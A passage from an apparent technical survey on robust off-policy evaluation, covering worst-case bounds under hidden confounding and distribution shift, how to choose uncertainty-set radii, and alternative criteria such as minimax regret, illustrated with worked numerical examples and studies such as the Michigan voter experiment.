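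Suppose half the group are compliers, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5, and a person's outcome may change the odds of being a complier by a factor of up to 5. The average and range alone imply that the compliers' average lies between 0.167 and 0.833, but those extremes require every outcome to be 0 or 1. If the data show outcomes spread evenly over the range, the sharp bounds are 0.333 and 0.667. Even with no limit on the odds, they are 0.25 and 0.75, because the compliers can't do worse on average than the lower half of the observed outcomes or better than the upper half. Park and colleagues applied the method to Oregon's lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid. Modest hidden differences between compliers and others were enough to make the data compatible with no effect on the compliers' mental health.

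### Hidden factors over many decisions

Small hidden influences can add up when they affect every decision. Suppose doctors make ten treatment decisions for each patient, and each time they treat a sturdy patient with probability 0.55 and a frail one with probability 0.45. The success rates are again 90% for the sturdy and 30% for the frail. If there were only one decision, the estimated value of treatment would be 0.63, close to the true value of 0.60. But to evaluate a policy of always treating, the analyst has to rely on patients who were treated all ten times. Each treatment multiplies the odds that such a patient is sturdy by 1.22, so 88% of them are sturdy and the estimate rises to 0.83.

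*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) found that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions when hidden factors affect every decision. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2020 paper's assumption limits the odds ratio by $\Gamma$ at each decision separately, so even a $\Gamma$ close to 1 may allow a large total bias.

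Namkoong and colleagues get informative bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision. In their example, doctors decide whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives at the hospital. An undiagnosed heart condition, which isn't in the log, may delay that decision and also worsen the outcome. Later decisions follow standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. They compute the worst case by minimising a loss function, and prove that the estimate is consistent. This method also works for continuous states and long horizons.

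In simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children, their bounds could still identify the better policy under meaningful amounts of confounding. A simpler bound was too conservative to do so even when the confounding was negligible. The improvement depends on the assumption that later decisions are not confounded, which can't be confirmed from the log and fails if doctors keep acting on what they see at the bedside.

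Bennett and colleagues allow hidden factors at every step but assume that new ones appear each time, which keeps their set of models rectangular. This assumption rules out hidden factors that persist, such as a patient's frailty throughout treatment, and those are the ones that can produce exponential bias.

### Choosing how to collect the data

If the analyst can still decide how to collect the data, a different policy can give a lower-variance estimate than the evaluated policy. Suppose the evaluated policy takes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and a simulator predicts success rates of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. One round under the evaluated policy gives an estimate with variance 0.148. If the analyst instead takes B a quarter of the time and reweights the results, the variance falls to 0.112.

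This advantage depends on the simulator being accurate. If A really succeeds half the time, the variance is 0.284 under the analyst's simulator-based choice and 0.248 under the policy itself. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, therefore look for the data-collecting policy whose highest variance over a set of models is lowest. If A's success rate can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the best choice in this example is to take B about 13% of the time. The variance is then at most 0.244, compared with up to 0.25 for the policy itself and up to 0.284 for the simulator-based choice. The analyst still estimates the policy's ordinary value in the environment that supplies the data, and the worst case concerns only the variance of that estimate.

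For policies that act over many steps, Chen and colleagues alternate between an inner search, which adjusts the transition probabilities to raise the variance, and an outer search, which adjusts the data-collecting policy to lower it. An optional KL penalty keeps the transition probabilities close to the simulator's. They prove that after $n$ rounds, the worst-case variance at the average of the policy parameters exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ plus the average error of the inner search. The bound holds for a class of policies in which the variance is a convex function of the parameters.

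The constant grows quickly with the number of steps $T$ because it contains a factor $C^{2T}T^3$, where $C$ is the largest importance weight at any step. With $C=2$ and $T=10$, that factor is about a billion. The proof also requires the inner search to come close to the worst model, but Chen and colleagues only show that it converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a local optimum.

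The experiments tested the method with neural-network policies on randomly generated decision problems with 30 states and 15 actions, and on a stock-control problem. When each data-collecting policy faced an adversary trained against it, its variance rose, and the robust policy's variance rose least. Two earlier methods for reducing variance did worse on this measure than running the evaluated policy itself. In a second test, all the methods faced the same changed environment, and the robust policy had the lowest variance. This test was harder on the evaluated policy than on the others, because the adversary that chose the environment had trained against the evaluated policy.

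## How large should the set be, and when is another criterion better?

A log from one environment can't show how far the next one will differ. Two firms might have identical American data, in which a policy succeeds with 80% of customers. One then enters a country where the policy succeeds with 75% of customers, and the other enters a country where it succeeds with 55%. The first firm needs a KL radius of about 0.007 for its set to include the new success rate and the second needs about 0.159, but any calculation on their data gives both the same radius.

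*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* notes that, without strong assumptions, training data alone do not identify the level of contamination, meaning the share of future cases that will come from another source. The data-driven methods in the 2019 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* assume that the data come from the distribution the set has to cover, so they give a radius for sampling error only. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with the stroke trial. They split their training data in two and found a Wasserstein distance of 0.03 between the halves, which they treat as a lower limit on the radius because both halves come from the same environment. This check can fail with KL divergence, because a patient profile that occurs in only one half can make the divergence infinite.

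### Differences between past environments

An analyst with data from several past environments can measure how much they differ and assume that the next one will differ about as much. Blanchet and colleagues did this with data from an experiment on 180,002 Michigan voters in 101 cities before the August 2006 primary. Each voter received either nothing or one of four letters, which ranged from a reminder of civic duty to a list of the neighbours' voting records. The reward was 1 if the person voted and 0 otherwise, minus an amount that ranged from 0.30 for sending nothing to 0.38 for the letter with the most social pressure.

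To estimate a radius, they picked a fifth of the cities at random and calculated the KL divergence of the voters there from the voters in the remaining cities. Part of the divergence came from recorded characteristics such as year of birth, which they grouped to keep the result finite. The rest came from differences in how similar voters responded to the same letter. They repeated this for 100 random splits, and about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

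They then left out one city at a time, learned a decision tree from the other cities, and estimated the tree's average reward in the omitted city.

| Radius used in training | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0991 | −0.1104 | −0.0358 |
| 0.1 | 0.0989 | −0.1007 | −0.0223 |
| 0.2 | 0.0895 | −0.0785 | −0.0217 |
| 0.3 | 0.0864 | −0.0677 | −0.0190 |
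| 0.4 | 0.0863 | −0.0677 | −0.0202 |

The robust trees did better in the bad cities, with a similar average reward. But part of this improvement may be due to how the trees were scored. The importance weight is 9 for a letter and 1.8 for no letter, so a tree that sends fewer letters gets a less noisy score. In a city of 1,000 voters, the score has a standard error of about 0.046 if everyone gets the strongest letter and 0.019 if nobody gets one. One of the trees that Blanchet and colleagues show, for a radius of 0.4, sends letters to almost nobody.

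The estimate of 0.2 also comes from comparing a pool of about 20 cities with the rest, although the test concerned single cities. Pooling averages out some of the differences, so a typical single city is probably further from the rest. Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of radius more a managerial decision than a scientific procedure.

Sometimes the analyst knows the new population's characteristics but not yet its outcomes. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied this case in *Beyond Reweighting*, using 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated social-science experiments on 25 hypotheses. They predicted each site's result from another site's data. When they assumed that the sites were alike, their 95% prediction intervals missed the actual result too often. The intervals still missed too often after correction for recorded traits such as age, gender and education.

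The recorded traits were more useful for judging how large the unexplained change might be. Jin and colleagues expressed the difference in each trait's average in standard deviations and took the root mean square over all traits. The change in the result that the traits did not explain, also in standard deviations, was usually smaller than this number. Suppose a new hospital's patients differ from the old ones by 0.2 on this measure, and the part of the reward that the traits don't explain has a standard deviation of 0.4. The unexplained change in the average reward should then be at most about 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Intervals built this way reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals from a KL worst case also covered the results but were much wider.

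The worst case is wider because it assumes that every change hurts the policy. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, contrast this with random shifts. For example, a population might have 100 equal groups, with the reward depending only on the group and each group's share changing at random. Most of the changes cancel, so the average reward typically moves about a tenth as far as it would in the chi-squared worst case for changes of the same size. For the same reason, a radius measured on all recorded variables, like the 0.2 for Michigan, can greatly overstate the change in the reward.

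Random cancellation is a reasonable assumption for laboratories that try to copy each other's experiments. Jin and colleagues warn that it may fail if one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. If the analyst can get some data from the new population, the data can guide the choice of robustness level directly, as Mo, Qi and Liu proposed in 2020. *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* (2020) considers other ways to use such data and suggests that the large set needed for a large shift may make the chosen policy too cautious.

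### Expert limits on what may shift

Experts may find it easier to name the variables that could change than to put a number on the change. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, build sets from such answers. If $Z$ stands for the named variables, every candidate model has the form

$$\nu(Z)\,P(\text{everything else}\mid Z),$$

where $\nu$ is a new distribution of $Z$ within some distance of the old one. In the earlier example, a policy succeeds with 90% of younger and 50% of older customers, and a quarter of customers are older. A KL radius of 0.1 on everything gives a worst-case value of 0.605. If only the age mix may shift, the same radius allows the share of older customers to rise to 46%, and the worst-case value is 0.717.

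Singh and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 1,440 states, in which discharge from intensive care earns 1 and death earns −1. They evaluated a policy learned from data in which a fifth of the patients were diabetic. The new environment could differ in the share of diabetics and in how much their glucose levels fluctuate. The policy's nominal value was −0.037, and its worst-case value was −0.662 when only the glucose dynamics could shift and −0.939 when everything could. The last value is too close to the minimum of −1 to be of much use in judging the policy, even though no next state could become more than 1.25 times as likely as in the data.

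Narrowing the set doesn't always help this much. In a grid world where an agent has to avoid a cliff, the nominal value was −1,136, and the worst-case values for the two sets were −1,416 and −1,448. The variable held fixed in the narrower set was random noise in this grid world, so fixing it made little difference.

A narrow set can also be too small. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues where only the named variable shifted, the narrow set gave the more accurate estimate for moderate shifts, but the set that let everything shift did better for large ones. They measured accuracy by the squared distance between the estimate and the policy's value in the new environment. Because a safe margin below that value counts as error, this measure doesn't show which set gives the more reliable lower bound.

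The experts may also name the wrong variables. *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (2022) calls it arguably restrictive to assume that similar people respond the same way everywhere. The paper instead holds people's characteristics fixed and lets the outcomes shift. In the Michigan data, both characteristics and outcomes could differ from city to city.

### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it with the data to get a posterior. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) uses this posterior to build a set of transition probabilities for each state and action. Each set is centred on the posterior mean and has the smallest radius that leaves out at most $\alpha/(SA)$ of the posterior probability, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$, every set then contains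 the true transition probabilities for its state and action.

In one of their examples, there are three states and one action, and the record shows ten transitions from one state, with 3, 2 and 5 going to the three possible next states. They measure distance by the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is at most 2. With a uniform prior and $\alpha=0.1$, the Bayesian radius is about 0.6. The standard distribution-free radius is

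$$\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\alpha}}\approx1.05 .$$

The Bayesian set is smaller because it uses the observed counts and the prior, whereas the other set's radius has to be large enough for every possible distribution.

These sets describe uncertainty about the environment that produced the data, so they also shrink as the log grows. To cover a new environment, the Bayesian model would have to include how environments vary. Learning this variation would again require data from several environments or a strong prior.

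### Sets that are too small or too large

If the new environment lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer holds. Shen and colleagues removed from their training data half of the patients who were not fully conscious, so the test population was sicker. Because they measured costs, the worst case is an upper bound. The average cost was 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. The KL bound was 0.30 at a radius of 0.01, 0.374 at 0.1 and 0.74 at 1. The first bound is clearly too low. The second is also too low, but by so little that sampling error could explain the gap. The third is valid but almost twice the test average.

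If the set is too large, worst-case values can't be used to compare policies. Over a KL set, the worst-case value reaches 0 at a radius of 1.61 for the policy with 80% success and at 2.30 for one with 90% success. Beyond 2.30 both policies score 0, although the second may be better in every plausible environment.

The exact radius often matters less for choosing a policy than for reporting its value. In a simulation by Blanchet and colleagues, a policy trained at radius 0.2 had a higher worst-case value than the non-robust one at every test radius from 0.02 to 0.4. Over that range, the robust policy's worst-case value fell from 0.216 to 0.065. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that have to coordinate. In an experiment with only three random seeds, their average return in a strongly shifted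 environment was 0.037 without robust training, 0.214 with a training radius of 0.1 and 0.254 with 0.2. Larger radii brought diminishing gains.

### The worst case as a function of the radius

An analyst who can't justify a single radius can report the worst-case value as a function of the radius. Suppose the alternative to the 0.8 policy is one that succeeds 65% of the time everywhere. With KL sets, the 0.8 policy's worst-case value falls to 0.65 at a radius of 0.061. The decision then depends only on whether the new environment could be further away than that.

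If both policies are vulnerable, the analyst can plot each one's worst-case value against the radius and look for the point where the curves cross. With contamination sets, the curves never cross before the radius reaches 1, because every policy with the same lowest possible reward loses value in the same proportion. Whether a critical radius exists can therefore depend on the choice of set.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, calculate the critical radius directly. They look for the smallest KL divergence at which the average cost $C$ reaches a threshold $y$, which is

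$$\sup_{\lambda}\;\bigl\{\lambda y-\log E[e^{\lambda C}]\bigr\}.$$

With a cost of 1 for failure and a threshold of 0.35, this gives the 0.061 above. They argue that people can state a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible divergence. They compare this approach to the case against smoking, which was credible because only an unrealistic amount of hidden confounding could have explained the link with lung cancer. Someone still has to judge whether a divergence of 0.061 is large.

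It is easier to judge how plausible a shift is when the measure concerns a single variable. If only the age mix can change, the share of older customers has to rise from 25% to 62.5% before the policy's value falls to 0.65, and a manager can check this against census figures. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) offers a measure of how much the recipients' characteristics must change to overturn an experimental finding. *The s-value* (2021) defines a stability score between 0 and 1, with versions in which only the distribution of one chosen variable may shift.

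The critical radius has an estimation bias of its own. Like the worst-case value, it is a convex function of the nominal model, so the plug-in estimate tends to make the policy look more stable than it is. With 100 trials of the 0.8 policy, the estimate of 0.061 is typically about 0.008 too high, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.04. (In the extremely rare sample without failures, it is infinite.)

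Heavy tails are a more serious problem. For costs whose tail resembles an exponential distribution with mean 1, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn show that cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data at a threshold of 2 and about 10,000 times as much at a threshold of 4, and no other estimator can avoid this.

Blanchet and colleagues suggest another use of the curve when choosing a policy. The decision maker sets a limit on how much value to give up, then picks the largest radius that stays within it. This radius reflects how much value the decision maker is willing to give up for protection, so it may still be smaller than the shift that occurs.

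### The objection that some models are more likely

The worst-case value does not depend on how likely each model is. This example compares the policy that succeeds with 90% of younger and 50% of older customers with one that succeeds with 65% of both groups. The candidate models are again the populations in which a quarter, half and three quarters of customers are older. Regret is the value a policy gives up compared with the best available policy under the same model.

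| | A quarter older | Half older | Three quarters older | Average | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven policy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Even policy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The even policy has the better worst case, but the uneven policy has the higher average under equal weights and the smaller maximum regret. If the third population has probability 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the uneven policy averages only 0.63 and is better only on maximum regret.

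In this example, the analyst doesn't need a full prior to choose between the policies. The even policy has the higher average only if the third population is more likely than the other two together, so anyone confident that it isn't can choose the uneven policy. The common reply that no credible prior exists is therefore weak here. It becomes strong when informed people disagree about whether the third population is that likely, for instance if their estimates of its probability range from 0.2 to 0.9.

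The axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler support judging a policy by its lowest expected value over a set of priors. They don't by themselves justify taking the worst case over the candidates, because the set need not include priors that give a single candidate probability 1. If the probability of the third population is at most 0.4, the lowest expected value of the uneven policy is $0.6\times0.70+0.4\times0.60=0.66$, so the uneven policy is also better in the worst case over these priors.

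*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* similarly describes the contamination radius as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. The worst-case value is then an ordinary average that assigns the lowest reward whenever the source is unreliable.

The probabilities of the populations don't matter if the policy has to meet a fixed minimum in every one. For example, if a contract requires a success rate of at least 0.62 in whichever population turns up, the even policy qualifies and the uneven one doesn't.

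### Other criteria and how to estimate them

An average over models needs a weight for each model. Song and Marrero cite work by Steimle and colleagues that chooses policies by such an average. It is the easiest criterion to estimate, because a weighted average of unbiased estimates is itself unbiased when the weights are fixed in advance, though it can be biased if the weights come from the same data as the values. With three independent trials and a standard error of 0.05 in each, the equally weighted average has a standard error of 0.029. The method also works for infinitely many models, because the analyst can draw a model at random, make one unbiased estimate under it, and repeat.

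A percentile over models also needs probabilities, but it keeps some of the worst case's caution. The 5th percentile is the value that the policy exceeds with 95% probability across the models. Petrik and Russell define a "safe return estimate" as any number that the policy's true value equals or exceeds with at least a chosen posterior probability, so the highest safe estimate at the 95% level is the 5th percentile under the posterior. For a fixed policy, the analyst can estimate this percentile by drawing models from the posterior and calculating the policy's value under each, without building a set.

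If the values are noisy estimates, a low percentile comes out too low. Suppose the true values are normally distributed across models, with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.05. Their 5th percentile is 0.618. Independent estimation errors with the same standard deviation spread the values further apart and lower the percentile to 0.584. Estimating each value more accurately reduces this bias, but drawing more models doesn't.

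Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities, but the analyst has to find the best policy under every model. According to Song and Marrero, Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain. Adding a policy that nobody chooses can also change the ranking. For example, a third policy might succeed with 35% of younger and 95% of older customers, for values of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Adding it raises the uneven policy's largest regret to 0.20 but leaves the even policy's at 0.15, so minimax regret now picks the even policy.

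For a fixed list of models, the plug-in estimate of the largest regret is too high on average, because it takes the best of several estimated values and then the largest of several estimated regrets, and both steps favor estimates that are too high. If we compare only the first two policies, using independent estimates with a standard error of 0.05, the estimated largest regret of the uneven policy averages 0.064 instead of the true 0.05. Evaluating both policies on the same customers would usually reduce this error, because the sampling errors would partly cancel in the difference.

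Song and Marrero's 2026 criterion limits a policy's loss under each model, measured against the best policy for that model. They point out that a policy with a high average or a high worst-case value can still fall far short of the optimum under some model. At a limit of 0.10, if only the even and uneven policies are available, the uneven policy passes and the even policy fails. If all three policies are available, none passes. In their hypertension study, the worst choices within the certified treatment sets lost an average of 0.0067 quality-adjusted life-years compared with the best policy under the nominal forecast.

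This criterion is much harder to check than a worst-case value. Song and Marrero prove that finding a model in which the policy's loss exceeds the limit is NP-hard, even for a rectangular set and a single fixed policy. Both the policy's value and the optimum change with the model, so checking only the extreme transition probabilities is not enough. In one three-state example, the largest loss at the extremes is about 1.43, but a model between them has a loss of 1.63.

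A simpler check subtracts the policy's lowest value from the highest optimal value, even if they occur under different models. The result is an upper bound on the policy's maximum loss. With the first two policies, it gives the uneven policy a loss of $0.80-0.60=0.20$, four times the true maximum. Song and Marrero tighten such bounds by comparing actions under the same parameters.

With a short list of models and estimated values, the analyst can require the estimated loss plus 1.645 standard errors to stay below the limit under every model. A policy whose true loss exceeds the limit under at least one model then passes in at most about 5% of large samples, however many models are listed. Good policies may also fail this test. For example, if the limit is 0.10 and the standard error of the loss is 0.03, the uneven policy passes only about half the time, although its true loss is 0.05.
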